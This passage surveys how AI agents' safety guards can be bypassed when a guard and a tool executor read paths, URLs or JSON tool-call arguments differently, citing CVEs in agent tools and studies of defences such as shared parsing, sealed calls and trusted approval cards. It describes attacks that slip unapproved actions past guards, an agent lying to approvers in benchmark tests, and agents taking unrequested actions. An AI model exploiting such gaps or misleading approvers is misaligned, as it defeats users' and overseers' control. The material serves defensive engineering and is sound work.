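These functions have limits. `os.Root` does not stop a path from crossing into another mounted file system, because creating such a mount normally requires administrator rights. On JavaScript platforms, Go lacks the necessary system calls, so the race remains. Above all, the protection covers only the program that uses it. A shell command such as `cp` opens its own files by path, so using these functions in an agent's file tool adds little protection if the agent also has an unrestricted shell. Restricting the shell requires an operating-system sandbox.

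### Two standards for web addresses

Web addresses, or URLs, have the same problems. In `https://library.example:443/guide?page=2`, the host is `library.example`, the port is 443, and `/guide?page=2` identifies a page on that host. A guard that limits which sites an agent can visit relies mostly on the host, so it must extract the same host from the URL as the program that fetches the page.

Normalizing web addresses is difficult because two sets of rules are in use. The internet's standards body published RFC 3986, and RFC 3987 extends it to characters outside ASCII. Browsers follow WHATWG's *URL*, a standard that a group of browser makers keeps updating and intends as a replacement for both RFCs. daniel.haxx.se's *URL Interop* lists the differences between the three documents.

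Some addresses are valid under one standard and invalid under another. In a GitHub review of a change to the WHATWG standard, Denicola (2026) mentions a form of host in square brackets that RFC 3986 allows and the WHATWG standard forbids. Several parsers may accept other addresses but convert them differently. Denicola's proposed summary of the differences uses the example `https://☕.EXAMPLE/`. The WHATWG rules convert it to `https://xn--53h.example/`, in lower case and with the cup written in Punycode, an encoding of Unicode names in plain letters, digits and hyphens. RFC 3986 rejects such a host and makes lower case optional. RFC 3987 suggests writing the character as percent codes, with an older conversion to Punycode as a fallback.

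The older and newer conversions can turn the same address into two different sites. For `straße.example`, the older one replaces "ß" with "ss", giving `strasse.example`, while the WHATWG rules keep the "ß" and encode it. A guard with an old library could approve `strasse.example` while the browser visits the other site.

A host can also be a number. An IPv4 address such as `192.0.2.10` is a 32-bit number usually written in four parts, but the WHATWG rules accept other notations. `http://192/` already appears as a valid address in an exchange with the standard's editor, van Kesteren (2014). Under the current rules it means `0.0.0.192`, whereas the RFC 3986 grammar treats the host as a name. Parsers also disagree about leading zeros. In `192.0.2.010`, some read the last part as decimal, giving 10, some read it as octal, giving 8, and others reject the address. In a code review on GitHub, developers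 of a URL library withdrew a change when they realized that their language's standard parser for such addresses did not match the WHATWG one.

Numeric forms of a host matter most to guards that block agents from private networks. Such a guard should convert the host to its 32-bit value and compare that with the forbidden ranges, because a list of forbidden spellings will always miss some.

### Comparing hosts exactly

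A prefix comparison fails even more easily on host names than on folders, because a host name ends with its most general part, while a file path starts with it. For example, `library.example.org` begins with `library.example` but belongs to whoever owns `example.org`. Anyone can register a domain and create a host name under it that starts with a trusted host name.

Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages had this flaw. The agent could visit trusted sites without asking, but the tool checked only whether the requested host started with the name of one of those sites. NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail* warns that an attacker could have registered a matching domain and received automatic requests, possibly containing the user's data. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111, and NVD published the entry in February 2026.

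An almost identical advisory came out the same month for LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. Its web crawler was meant to stay on the site where it started, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026) reports that the crawler compared the beginnings of the addresses as text and didn't check for private network addresses. LangChain fixed both flaws in version 1.1.14.

A third agent, Browser Use, looked for the host in the wrong place in a URL. URLs can carry a user name before the host, as in `https://anna@library.example/`. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) records that Browser Use, which operates a web browser, mishandled the user name part when it checked its list of allowed domains. Version 0.1.45 fixed the error. A guard that doesn't need user names in URLs can reject URLs that contain them.

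To compare hosts reliably, the guard parses the URL with the same parser as the program that will fetch it, which yields the host in canonical form, and then tests whether the entire host equals an entry on the list. If a rule should also cover subdomains such as `archive.library.example`, the guard can split both names at the dots and compare the parts from the right. Testing only whether the text ends with `library.example` would also match `mylibrary.example`, which is a separate domain.

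Exact comparison also keeps the program from confusing look-alike letters. A hostname with a Cyrillic "а" has a different Punycode form from the same name with a Latin "a", so it doesn't match the Latin name on the list. A person who approves visits may still confuse the two, so the approval prompt should show the Punycode form when a name mixes scripts.

### Redirects and changing addresses

Validating the first URL covers only the first request. A web server can answer with a redirect, which sends the client to another URL, and most programs follow it automatically. LangChain's repaired crawler validated the starting address but followed redirects without checking them, so a public site could redirect it to a private network. The follow-up advisory at GCVE calls this a "check-then-act" gap. CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-27795* describes the second repair, in version 1.1.18, which turns off automatic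 redirects and validates each new target before following it. Redirects can also start from a trusted site, since many sites have pages that forward visitors to any address included in a link.

A host name can also resolve to different addresses at different times. Before connecting, a program looks up the name's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS), and the domain's owner controls the result. If a guard looks up `library.example`, finds a public address and approves the request, the fetching program may look up the name again a moment later and receive a private address. Resolving a file path twice can create the same problem.

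The fix is also the same in principle. One component looks up the name once, checks the numeric address, and connects to that address without a second lookup. It still sends the original host name to the server, which needs it to choose the right site and to prove its identity with a certificate. The component repeats these steps for each redirect. If the agent can reach the network in several ways, such as a browser, a shell and a crawler, it is easier to put this check in a single proxy that all connections must use than to fix each program separately. The proxy can check where a connection goes, but not whether a permitted site passes the data on to someone else.

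## Tool-call arguments, JSON parsers and schemas

A guard has to extract a path or host from the JSON text of the tool call before checking it. The executor extracts the value again, often with a different parser, and the JSON standard allows the two parsers to return different values from the same text. A guard that compares paths and hosts correctly can therefore still check a different value from the one the executor uses.

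### Repeated names

In RFC 8259, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, Bray (2017) writes that the names in a JSON object, such as `"colour"` in `{"colour": "green"}`, "SHOULD be unique". In internet standards, a capitalized "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so an object that repeats a name is still valid JSON.

Suppose an agent controls a lamp, and the policy lets it choose green but not red. A tool call arrives with these arguments:

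`{"colour": "green", "colour": "red"}`

Suppose a JSON object gives the lamp's colour twice, first as green and then as red. A guard that keeps the first value allows the call, but an executor that keeps the last value turns the lamp red. In the notation of the safety condition, p_G(x) is in A and p_T(x) is not, although both programs follow the standard. Bray calls the behaviour of software that receives an object with duplicate keys "unpredictable". Many parsers return only the last pair, some return all of them, and others report an error.

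The weak wording goes back to the first JSON standard. In *JSON*, a message to a programming mailing list, O'Keefe (2011) recalls asking the standard's author, Douglas Crockford, about repeated names. Crockford replied, "The RFC SHOULD have said MUST." A parallel standard, ECMA-404, places no restriction on names. In October 2025 a reader reported this mismatch as an error, and RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) lists the report as rejected a day later.

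Some languages have their own rule for duplicate JSON keys. *JSON Lesson* (2013) quotes the JavaScript standard, under which a later value overwrites an earlier one. A guard that keeps the first value therefore reads duplicate keys differently from every tool that uses JavaScript's built-in parser.

The problem is older than AI agents. Bishop Fox, a security company, surveyed 49 JSON parsers and catalogued their inconsistencies. In 2017, users of the database CouchDB could make themselves administrators by repeating a key in a JSON object, because two parsers resolved the repeated key differently.

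### Other choices left to the parser

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz divide the work of turning text into a call into six steps. Two components can make different choices at each one:

| Step | Choice | Two possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the call ends | What to do if the text stops early | Close the unfinished object, or report an error |
| Decode the characters | Whether to search the text before or after decoding | `Zo\u00eb`, or "Zoë" |
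| Build the object | Which names belong to the same field | `Colour` sets the field `colour`, or is a separate field |
| Assign types | Whether to convert values | `"12"` stays text, or becomes the number 12 |
| Apply the schema | What to do about undeclared and missing fields | Fill in a default, or leave the field out |
| Match each decision to its call | Whether to go by position or by ID | The first call in the list, or the call with a given ID |

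Incomplete text is common because many providers send the arguments in pieces while the model is still writing them. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut argument texts at ten points and gave the pieces to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, a parser for unfinished JSON in the agent framework LangChain returned 1, a value the model had never written. Strict parsers reported an error. If a guard with a spending limit used the lenient parser before the full text arrived, it could approve a payment of 1 that later became 12.

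A filter that searches the raw text of a tool call can miss words that contain escaped characters. JSON lets a program write "ë" as `\u00eb`, and Python's standard library escapes accented letters by default, so a filter looking for the client name "Zoë" can miss it in an ordinary call. Escapes don't cause a mismatch between two JSON parsers, since all the parsers in the study decoded them identically.

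A guard and a tool can also read large integers differently. Many programs store every number in a format with 53 significant bits, and Bray notes that programs read integers identically only up to 2⁵³ − 1. Above that range, a program may round 9,007,199,254,740,993 down to 9,007,199,254,740,992. If the number identifies an invoice and only one of the two programs rounds it, the guard and the tool can look up different invoices.

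JSON Schema, the language used to declare tool arguments, accepts undeclared fields unless the schema's author sets `additionalProperties` to false. If a lamp tool's schema declares only `colour`, a validator will accept a call that also contains `brightness`. Some executors drop the extra field, but others pass it to the tool, so a guard that checks only declared fields can let an unexamined value through.

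A guard's decision can be applied to the wrong call even when every component parses the arguments identically. A model may request several calls at once, each with its own ID. For example, the guard might approve the first call, which reads a file, and deny the second, which deletes one. If the guard records its decisions by position and the executor looks up calls by ID, reordering the calls can attach the approval to the deletion.

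### How many components disagree

To measure these differences, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave identical bytes to twelve argument parsers and five schema validators. The parsers included those of Python, Go and two official software kits (SDKs) for building MCP clients and servers. They converted every result to a canonical form with sorted names and labelled types, so differences in layout did not count. They also checked published tool schemas.

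| Input | Components compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arguments | All pairs | No differences |
| 22 objects with repeated or disguised names | 55 pairs of deployed parsers | 43 pairs read at least one object differently |
| The same 22 objects | The two MCP SDKs | No differences |
| 22 values of awkward types | The two MCP SDKs | One SDK accepted 21 that the other rejected |
| 4,693 published tool schemas | Validators, and software with and without defaults | 558 schemas gave different arguments or verdicts |

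A disguised name differs from a declared one, for example in a capital letter, but some parsers treat the two as the same field.

The 55 pairs come from eleven parsers, because the twelfth was a special configuration for isolating one behaviour. The eleven include three configurations of Python's parser and two versions of one Go library, so not all are independent products. The researchers also wrote the 22 objects to provoke disagreement. The result of 43 out of 55 therefore shows that most pairs can disagree, but not how often they do in daily use.

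Two design choices explain the pattern: which copy of a repeated name a parser uses, and which names it treats as the same. The programming language mattered less, since two Go parsers parsed some objects differently while the two SDKs parsed all of them the same way.

The type test on the SDKs found only two kinds of difference. Twenty of the 21 values were integers too large for 64 bits, and the other was a number in quotation marks. If the guard fails closed, a call that either the guard or the executor rejects does not run. The danger is that a guard accepts a value but applies no rule to it. For example, a rule that blocks numbers above 10 may ignore the text `"12"`, which the executor then converts to a number.

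The schemas came from the 100 most-used servers in a public MCP registry and six official reference servers, which together offered 5,778 tools. Every tool accepted undeclared fields at the top level. Outcomes differed for 558 schemas, 17 of them because validators disagreed about whether the schema was valid. For the other 541, about 97%, the arguments differed depending on whether a component filled in default values.

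Almost none of the tools specified which version of JSON Schema they used. An MCP proposal requires schemas without a stated version to conform to the 2020-12 edition, but Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that each SDK still applies its own default. According to its July 2026 changelog, the protocol has also relaxed earlier restrictions and now allows tool schemas to use any keyword from that edition (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers can therefore describe arguments more precisely, but validators have more features on which to differ.

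### Disagreements in ordinary use

Models often leave out optional fields, such as `max_lines` in the `read_file` example. This matters when a field's default value affects the guard's decision. Suppose a calendar tool for deleting events has an optional field, `notify_guests`, that defaults to true, and the guard requires confirmation before the agent emails anyone outside the company. If the model omits the field and the guard does not fill in defaults, the guard treats the call as only a deletion, and the tool emails every guest, including any outside the company, without confirmation.

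In the tests of Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, OpenAI's strict mode, which forces the model's output to follow the schema, removed this difference because every call was complete. But providers support different schemas. Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's strict mode both rejected every request whose schema used `oneOf`, a keyword for choosing exactly one of several alternatives. OpenAI's default mode accepted the same schema. A developer who rewrites a schema for one provider could easily leave the guard with the old version.

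Agent software also repairs malformed calls to keep work going. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system of agents for physics simulations, supports models that write tool calls in different ways. When a model puts a call in its ordinary reply, the software tries four methods in turn:

1. Parse the whole reply as JSON.
2. Look for JSON inside a marked block of code.
3. Extract the first part of the reply in curly brackets.
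4. Close any missing brackets in a truncated object, and fall back on pattern matching if necessary.

One model also occasionally packed its arguments into a string inside another string, so the tools unwrap such strings until they reach an object. These repairs are sensible for a simulation that would otherwise stop. But a guard placed before the last repair would check an incomplete object or a plain string, while the tool would receive the repaired arguments.

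Gateways can introduce a different kind of error when they translate a tool call into a web request. In the query part of a web address, an ampersand separates fields. If a gateway inserts the title `Q&A notes` without encoding it, the receiving server reads `Q` as the title and treats the rest as the start of another field. The web client can't repair the request afterwards because the original boundaries between the fields are gone. Agentgateway, an open-source gateway, fixed a flaw of this type (CVE-2026-29791) in version 0.12.0, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. It now encodes the values it inserts into paths and queries, and stops arguments from replacing protected headers.

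### What models pass into a call

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also built attacks on benchmark tasks, in which executors ran actions the guard had not approved. Most of these attacks required control of a tool server or a component on the call's path, because an attacker who only writes content has to get irregular text through the model.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested ten models, six commercial and four with published weights, in 25 trials each. In each trial, the model read a document that asked it to copy several odd values exactly, then had to call a second tool. No model wrote a repeated or disguised name into the call itself.

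The 250 trials are weaker evidence about repeated names than their number suggests, because most of the services returned an object that software had already parsed, which would have hidden a repetition. The researchers could see the model's raw text in only 75 of these trials and in 120 more with other wording. None of those 195 trials had a repetition, so the true rate for those prompts is probably below 2%, but other documents could give different results.

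The models did copy irregular text when it belonged inside a string. Some tools accept a whole JSON document as the value of one argument, for example to import saved settings. The models preserved the document's repeated or disguised names in 228 of 248 calls when asked to copy it exactly. The first parser treats the document as ordinary text, but the tool then parses it again, so the same choices about names, types and escapes recur. Only 24 of the 5,778 tools in the survey (about 0.4%) described an argument of this kind, and none marked it in the schema, where a guard could find it automatically.

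Resistance to prompt injection does not predict whether a model will copy altered text. In a separate test with 25 trials of each kind, Qwen3.8-27B never followed an instruction in a document but copied altered text from it 19 times. Llama-3.3-70B followed the instruction every time and never copied the altered text. A developer who tests only whether a model obeys hidden instructions would miss Qwen's copying.

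Models also fill in the fields that a schema declares. When the researchers added a required field called `encoding` to a file-reading tool, without instructions about its contents, three models filled it with the ordinary value `utf-8` in 24 of 25 trials. Developers want this behavior after a normal update. But if the guard still has the earlier schema, it treats the new field as undeclared and may let the value through unchecked.

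### Fixes that moved the disagreement

OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) describes CVE-2026-27896, a flaw in the official MCP SDK for Go. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for JSON requests that requires exact field names. The SDK used Go's standard parser, which ignores letter case and treats the long "ſ" as an "s". A policy layer that checked for exact names could therefore miss a message that the SDK accepted. The Python and TypeScript SDKs would have rejected the same message. In February 2026 the maintainers announced that version 1.3.1 fixes the flaw by using a different parser.

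Three weeks later, a second advisory, OSV's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026), reported a flaw in the replacement parser. The new parser distinguished between uppercase and lowercase letters, but it ignored a null character at the end of a name, so it treated some names as identical that other parsers treated as different. Fixing this required a new version of the parser and another SDK release, 1.4.1. OSV lists this flaw's severity as 8.2 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for the flaw that switching parsers had fixed.

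Go's developers had known about the original behaviour for years. cyberphone (2016), in *encoding/json*, a report on the language's issue tracker, had pointed it out a decade earlier. Tsai, Martí and colleagues (2025), in *A new experimental Go API for JSON*, call it "a potential security vulnerability" but explain that Go's promise of compatibility makes such behaviour practically impossible to change in the existing package. They therefore designed a second one. Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) compares the default settings:

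| | Original package | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated names | Keeps the last copy | Reports an error |
| Letter case in names | Ignores it | Requires an exact match |
| Undeclared names | Accepts them | Accepts them |

The new package arrived in Go 1.27, but the original "will never go away", according to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*. A team that upgrades only its guard can therefore cause the guard and executor to parse the same arguments differently. While both use the original package, both treat `Colour` as the field that sets the lamp's colour. After the upgrade, the guard treats `Colour` as an undeclared field, accepts it by default and finds no colour to check, but the executor still changes the lamp's colour.

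The guard can avoid this by also rejecting undeclared names. With that option on, the new package rejected all 22 objects in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's test of names. The migration guide also describes `jsonsplit`, a tool that runs both versions on live data and reports any difference without changing the program's results. It roughly doubles the processing work, so developers can restrict it to a random sample of calls.

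A gateway can pass its own reading on to components that parse strictly. GitLab's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026) describes a flaw in Envoy AI Gateway, which routes tool calls to MCP servers. It matters when a separate policy proxy checks calls before they reach the gateway:

1. The proxy reads field names exactly, approves the tool named in the standard field and forwards the call.
2. The gateway ignores letter case, so a second field with different capitals can overwrite the first.
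3. The gateway writes a new call, with the standard field name and the overwritten value.
4. The server receives a well-formed call and has nothing irregular to reject.

Version 0.6.0 fixed the flaw. GCVE's *Envoy AI Proxy* (2026), a longer copy of the advisory, traces it to two libraries that ignored letter case: the parser in the MCP Go SDK and a separate JSON library built for speed. Updating the SDK alone would probably have left the gateway vulnerable through the other library.

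Rewriting a call is safe when the guard checks the rewritten version, as with Akhavani and colleagues' repair tool, but here the guard checked the call before it was rewritten. The gateway advisory recommends matching names exactly, rejecting unknown fields in the parts reserved for the protocol, and rewriting calls only where necessary.

### Why the audit log looks correct

In the advisory's demonstration of the gateway flaw, the policy proxy logged that a harmless tool had passed its check, while the server ran a restricted one. The log accurately recorded what the proxy had read. In the lamp example, a guard's log would similarly record "green, allowed". Anyone who later compared that log with the policy would find no violation, and might look for the fault in the lamp or the model.

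Storing the original text preserves the evidence but doesn't make it easy to find. A log viewer that parses the text will show only one copy of the repeated name, possibly the same one the guard checked. A person reading the raw text can overlook a repetition in a long call. A digital signature that covers only the original bytes doesn't help either, because those bytes arrived unchanged.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend logging both the call that the guard approved and what the executor received. A program can then compare the two records and flag any differences. It should compare parsed values, since Yang and colleagues found that comparing text produces false alarms. It should also treat defaults the same way in both records. Of 1,120 ordinary calls that the researchers collected from commercial models, 200 omitted a field with a default value. If only the executor filled in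 the default, a comparison that didn't account for this would flag all 200.

The comparison finds a mismatch only after the tool has run, when someone can still turn the lamp back to green but can't recall the emails to the calendar guests. It is most useful as a temporary measure until the guard and the executor share a parse, the only design that held up among the defences the researchers compared.

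## Designs that make the checked action the one that runs

To prevent a mismatch rather than detect it afterwards, the executor must run exactly the call the guard approved. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested several defences meant to ensure this, assuming the attacker knows which one is in use.

### What the defences stopped

The largest test used 7,412 argument texts with altered names, values and numbers. When a name was repeated, the guard kept the first copy and the executor kept the last. An input counted as getting past the guard if the executor performed the attacker's action instead of the approved one.

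| Defence | Inputs that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 361 |
| Strict validation against the schema | 352 |
| The guard parses once and forwards the original text | 361 |
| Shared parse | 0 |

The other 7,051 inputs did no damage even without a defence, because the guard refused them, a parser rejected them or the executor ran the approved action.

Strict validation stopped only nine inputs because most of the altered calls satisfied the schema, which describes the fields and types a call may contain. In the lamp example, green and red are both valid colours. The validator also parses the text separately, and the executor then parses the original again.

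Parsing once at the guard made no difference, because the guard still forwarded the original text. This is the JSON version of the "parse-then-shell gate" that Li describes for commands. A gateway that inspects calls without rewriting them works the same way.

A guard can also run two parsers and reject any call on which they disagree. In a smaller test, this blocked exact repetitions of a name, because one parser kept the first copy and the other kept the last. It missed names that both parsers treated as separate but the executor treated as the same. Using the executor's own parser as one of the two fixed this, but that pair missed names that differed only in letter case when the guard used Go's parser. No pair helped a filter that searches the raw text, because JSON parsers all decode escapes in the same way. Comparing parsers therefore works only if the pair disagrees on every call that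 the guard and the executor parse differently.

OpenAI's strict mode addresses a different problem by making the model's output complete. It has no effect on changes a gateway makes later or on a schema that someone else controls.

The shared parse let no attacks through with any of six combinations of guard and executor, and it blocked none of the 1,120 ordinary calls from commercial models. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz designed both the defence and the test inputs, so someone else might find a case they missed. But the safety condition predicts this result, since the executor no longer interprets the original text.

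### The shared parse, step by step

For example, the approved schema for the calendar tool that deletes events declares `event` and `notify_guests`, which defaults to true. The model writes `{"notes": "moved", "event": "Dentist"}`.

1. **Parse.** The software waits for the complete text and parses it once. If the operator has marked an argument as containing JSON text, the software parses that too.
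2. **Keep the approved fields.** It drops `notes`, which the schema doesn't declare, and sets `notify_guests` to true. It does the same inside nested objects.
3. **Check.** The guard applies its rules to the resulting object. It finds that the call will email the guests, and asks the user.
4. **Serialize.** If the executor is a separate program, the guard writes the approved object as canonical text: `{"event":"Dentist","notify_guests":true}`.
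5. **Seal.** The guard uses a secret key, which it shares with the executor, to compute a code from this text and the call's unique ID.
6. **Execute.** The executor checks the seal before it parses anything and runs the call only under that ID. It also seals the result, so that nobody can pass off one call's result as another's.

When the guard and the tool run in the same process, the software can pass the same object to both and skip the serialization and the seal.

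Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz suggest the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), published as RFC 8785, for the canonical text. JCS sorts property names, removes optional whitespace, escapes characters only where JSON requires it, and writes numbers in one fixed format. The executor still has to parse the text, but reasonable parsers should all read it the same way.

JCS leaves some equivalence problems unsolved. It limits numbers to 53 significant bits, so a long invoice number must be sent as a string. It also leaves letters unchanged, so the two spellings of "é" remain different strings, and the guard and the tool still need the same rule for comparing names.

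Removing parts of the design one at a time showed that each has a purpose:

| Part removed | What got through |
|---|---|
| Dropping undeclared fields | 48 of 7,412 inputs, with one executor |
| Dropping them inside nested objects | 48 of 7,412 inputs, with the same executor |
| Parsing JSON text inside strings | Up to 148 of 7,412 inputs, depending on the executor |
| The seal | Repeated names inserted after the check, with five of six executors |

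Dropping fields also protects against a tool server that adds a field to the schema after approval. In 190 calls written for such a server, the shared parse removed the extra field, so the server never received the data in it. The server then rejected the calls because its own schema required the field, which at least makes the problem visible. An operator can get the same protection without a shared parse by setting `additionalProperties` to false in the approved schema, so that the guard denies such calls.

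The tested version does not check types or handle schemas that offer alternatives, such as those with `oneOf`, so the guard still needs a validator. It parses text inside a string only if the schema marks that argument, and no schema in the researchers' survey did. The seal does not protect against anyone who holds the key. Someone could also resend a sealed call while it is still valid, unless the executor records which calls it has already run.

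### Argument lists and handles

The same principle applies to shell commands. A guard can approve an argument list and have the operating system start the program with that list, so no shell interprets the text again. For the earlier copying command, the guard would approve `["cp", "meeting notes.txt", "/home/anna/notes-2026.txt"]`. The software has to resolve the home folder and the year first, so that the check covers the resolved values.

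The first item in an argument list can still cause a mismatch between the program checked and the program run, because the system may search several folders for a program called `cp`. Giving the program's full path avoids that search. Many programs also accept `--` as a sign that only data follows, which keeps a file name that begins with a hyphen from acting as an option. On Windows, the operating system passes a program one string instead of a list, so the program has to split it into arguments again.

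An argument list can't express a pipe or a loop. The agent's software has to build those from separate calls, as Li's gate does for part of Bash, or send the command to a person. A list that starts an interpreter with a script as one argument also brings back the original problem, because the guard then has to analyze the script.

The same principle applies to file handles and numeric network addresses. The tool uses the handle or address that the guard checked instead of looking up the name again.

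*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a study of approvals for agents' actions, contains the closest test of this idea. The researchers simulated a symbolic link whose target changed after the user had approved a write. The change succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and never when it covered the resolved action. However, their system can resolve links only if the program that writes the file runs on the same machine as the gateway. It also stores the resolved path, which is still a name and can lead to a different file if someone replaces a folder after the path is resolved. Storing a handle instead would cover that case.

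### Showing people the action that will run

When a person approves a call, the software should produce the display from the parsed call that the executor will run, not from the raw JSON.

Kodathala and colleagues divide this into two requirements. Effect binding ties an approval to one exact action, and trusted rendering means software outside the agent's control creates the approval screen from that action. European payment rules already require something similar. A payment code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer was shown.

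Their test system, ASU, puts a gateway on a separate machine from the agent:

1. The gateway converts the proposed call into a canonical description, Δ, which includes the tool, every argument, the recipients or files involved, the session and an expiry time.
2. It computes a digest, h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)). This is a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any detail of Δ changes.
3. It creates an approval card from Δ and displays it on the user's phone.
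4. If the user agrees, the phone signs a message that commits to h with a passkey, a secret key stored on the device.
5. The gateway executes its stored Δ once. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing.

The card must follow strict rules because a correct description can still mislead. It puts quotation marks around text to distinguish the word "true" from the value true, makes invisible characters visible, and lists every recipient in the title. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box labelled untrusted.

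Above all, two different actions must never produce the same card. Kodathala and colleagues found that MCP's form for asking users questions does not guarantee this, because it forwards whatever message the server wrote. In their test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical requests. MCP's specification already directs sensitive interactions to a different mode.

The source of the text a model reads can change its decision. In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent adds a hidden copy to a second address. The researchers asked 15 language models to approve or refuse the email. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, but refused it when they read the card.

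The full test had 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious:

| What the models read | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The card made from the call | 98% | 16% |

Most of the wrong refusals were due to the test emails, which contained placeholders instead of real text. The placeholder was a stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate of wrong refusals would have been about 2%. A more detailed card also gives an approver more to object to, so wrong refusals are likely to increase somewhat in real use too.

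A second set of tests used simulated approvers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that includes injected instructions. When the agent lied about its action, 54% of attacks succeeded if the approver saw the agent's description, and 3% succeeded if the approver saw the card and compared it with the task. The card made no difference for an approver who believed the agent's explanation. Showing that approver the card without the explanation reduced the success rate to 5%, so a cautious designer should leave the explanation out.

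No people took part in these tests. Anthropic's testers paid less attention as a session went on and approved most of the dangerous commands their prompts displayed, so an accurate card probably helps people less than it helped the models. In the simulations, an agent could still win approval 45% to 60% of the time by sending many requests, even when their number was limited. The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted card on the agent's own machine, but no test involved tampering with that machine's display.

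The evidence for binding is stronger than the evidence for rendering. Kodathala and colleagues used a program for analysing security protocols to prove that ASU executes only what the user approved, and only once for each approval. The proof that the user approved the action assumes that the user decides from the trusted part of the card, that only the user can register a phone, and that the page shows the card that matches the signature.

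Many existing tools lack this protection. The researchers audited ten agent frameworks and related tools, two of which had two approval mechanisms each. They could measure whether the approved action stayed fixed in eight of the mechanisms. Three kept it fixed, one did so partially, and four allowed it to change after approval. Developers can close some of these gaps, for example by letting only a trusted service resume a paused run.

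### Comparing the result with the approval

Even an approval bound to every argument of a call doesn't cover the call's further effects. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested one coding agent for six kinds of mismatch between approval and execution, and found that a token tied to the call's details fixed some of them but not those caused by a command's further effects.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses those effects with a system called EffectMatch. In its main example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database also contains a trigger, a rule that runs automatically after a change, which adds a notification that nobody approved. A guard can miss this notification even if it interprets the command correctly.

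EffectMatch has the application state the approved changes, A, before execution. It then runs the command in a database transaction, which keeps the changes provisional, and records all the changes that occurred, E. There are three possible verdicts:

- **Exact:** the record is complete and E = A. The system makes the changes permanent.
- **Diverged:** the record is complete but E differs from A. The system undoes the changes.
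- **Indeterminate:** the system can't establish that it recorded everything. It does not accept the result.

The system saves the verdict, so a later step can't mistake a rejected update for a successful one, even after a restart.

Zhang and colleagues used 38 pairs of cases to show why checking actions before they run is not enough. Both cases in a pair looked identical before execution, but one had a hidden harmful effect. An approver that allows x clean cases must also allow their x harmful counterparts, so it can stop at most 38 − x harmful cases. The model GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 clean cases and stopped 30 harmful ones, exactly this limit. Checking the results after execution distinguished the harmful case from the clean one in all 38 pairs.

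The largest evaluation covered 206 business tasks, such as changing orders and travel bookings, with three runs of each version:

| Out of 618 runs | Direct execution | Undo after any tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results saved | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved after an omitted change | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved after a repeated change | 138 | 138 | 0 |

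Undoing everything after an error was worse than EffectMatch both at keeping correct results and at catching wrong ones. It discarded 21 correct results in which the agent had recovered from an error, and it missed wrong results that produced no error.

The approved results in this evaluation came from earlier successful runs of the same tasks, so it tested the comparison, not whether an application can state the right result in advance. For 12 of the tasks, the researchers independently worked out the approved results from the requests and the business rules. EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results and saved all 36 correct ones. With the comparison turned off, the system saved all 117 wrong ones.

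The added time is small compared with the seconds an agent spends waiting for its model. EffectMatch typically added about one millisecond to the simulated business tasks. Checking that a PostgreSQL database had no unmonitored routes for changes raised the time for one operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

The main limitation is that many outside services can't hold a change for inspection. EffectMatch can only read their results afterwards and stop later steps. In a test with GitHub, it detected an unexpected change to a title but left the new title in place. The application also has to specify the right result in detail, which is realistic for a refund but much less so for a request to repair a program.

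### Filters and sandboxes

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a program can do, such as which files it can open and which network addresses it can contact. Some people argue that only such limits are a security boundary and that rules about command text merely catch mistakes, though others still dispute this. Anthropic's advice to use a sandbox for limits that must always hold is close to this view.

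The safety condition supports enforcing limits in the operating system. The system applies them when a program opens a file, so they don't depend on any earlier interpretation of the command. In 2000, file permissions protected some of Microsoft's web servers this way after the path check failed. The fragile denylists that Chen and Lin collected also show that a list of forbidden commands guarantees little, even when a guard matches commands against it correctly.

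Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and reached a similar conclusion about isolation. Rashidi traces most of the work to four underlying problems, such as permissions that remain valid after the situation has changed. Sandboxes don't directly solve any of these problems, but they limit the damage from all of them.

The other side replies that a sandbox protects only people who use one, and many don't. Rashidi's survey describes coding agents as having "broad, largely unsandboxed tool access", but it does not measure how many users turn sandboxes off. It also covers a study by Zhong and colleagues of 290 public reports of misuse, which found that users often have to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. Some will choose unrestricted access because it is more convenient.

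A sandbox also can't check whether the user wants an action it permits. If the agent may edit a project folder, the sandbox lets it correct one file or delete them all. Rashidi cites OverEager-Bench, a benchmark in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not state the limits of the task, and in none when it did. Rule-based filters have the same weakness because they also check whether a kind of action is permitted. Only a person or a classifier that considers the user's request can assess whether the user wants the action.

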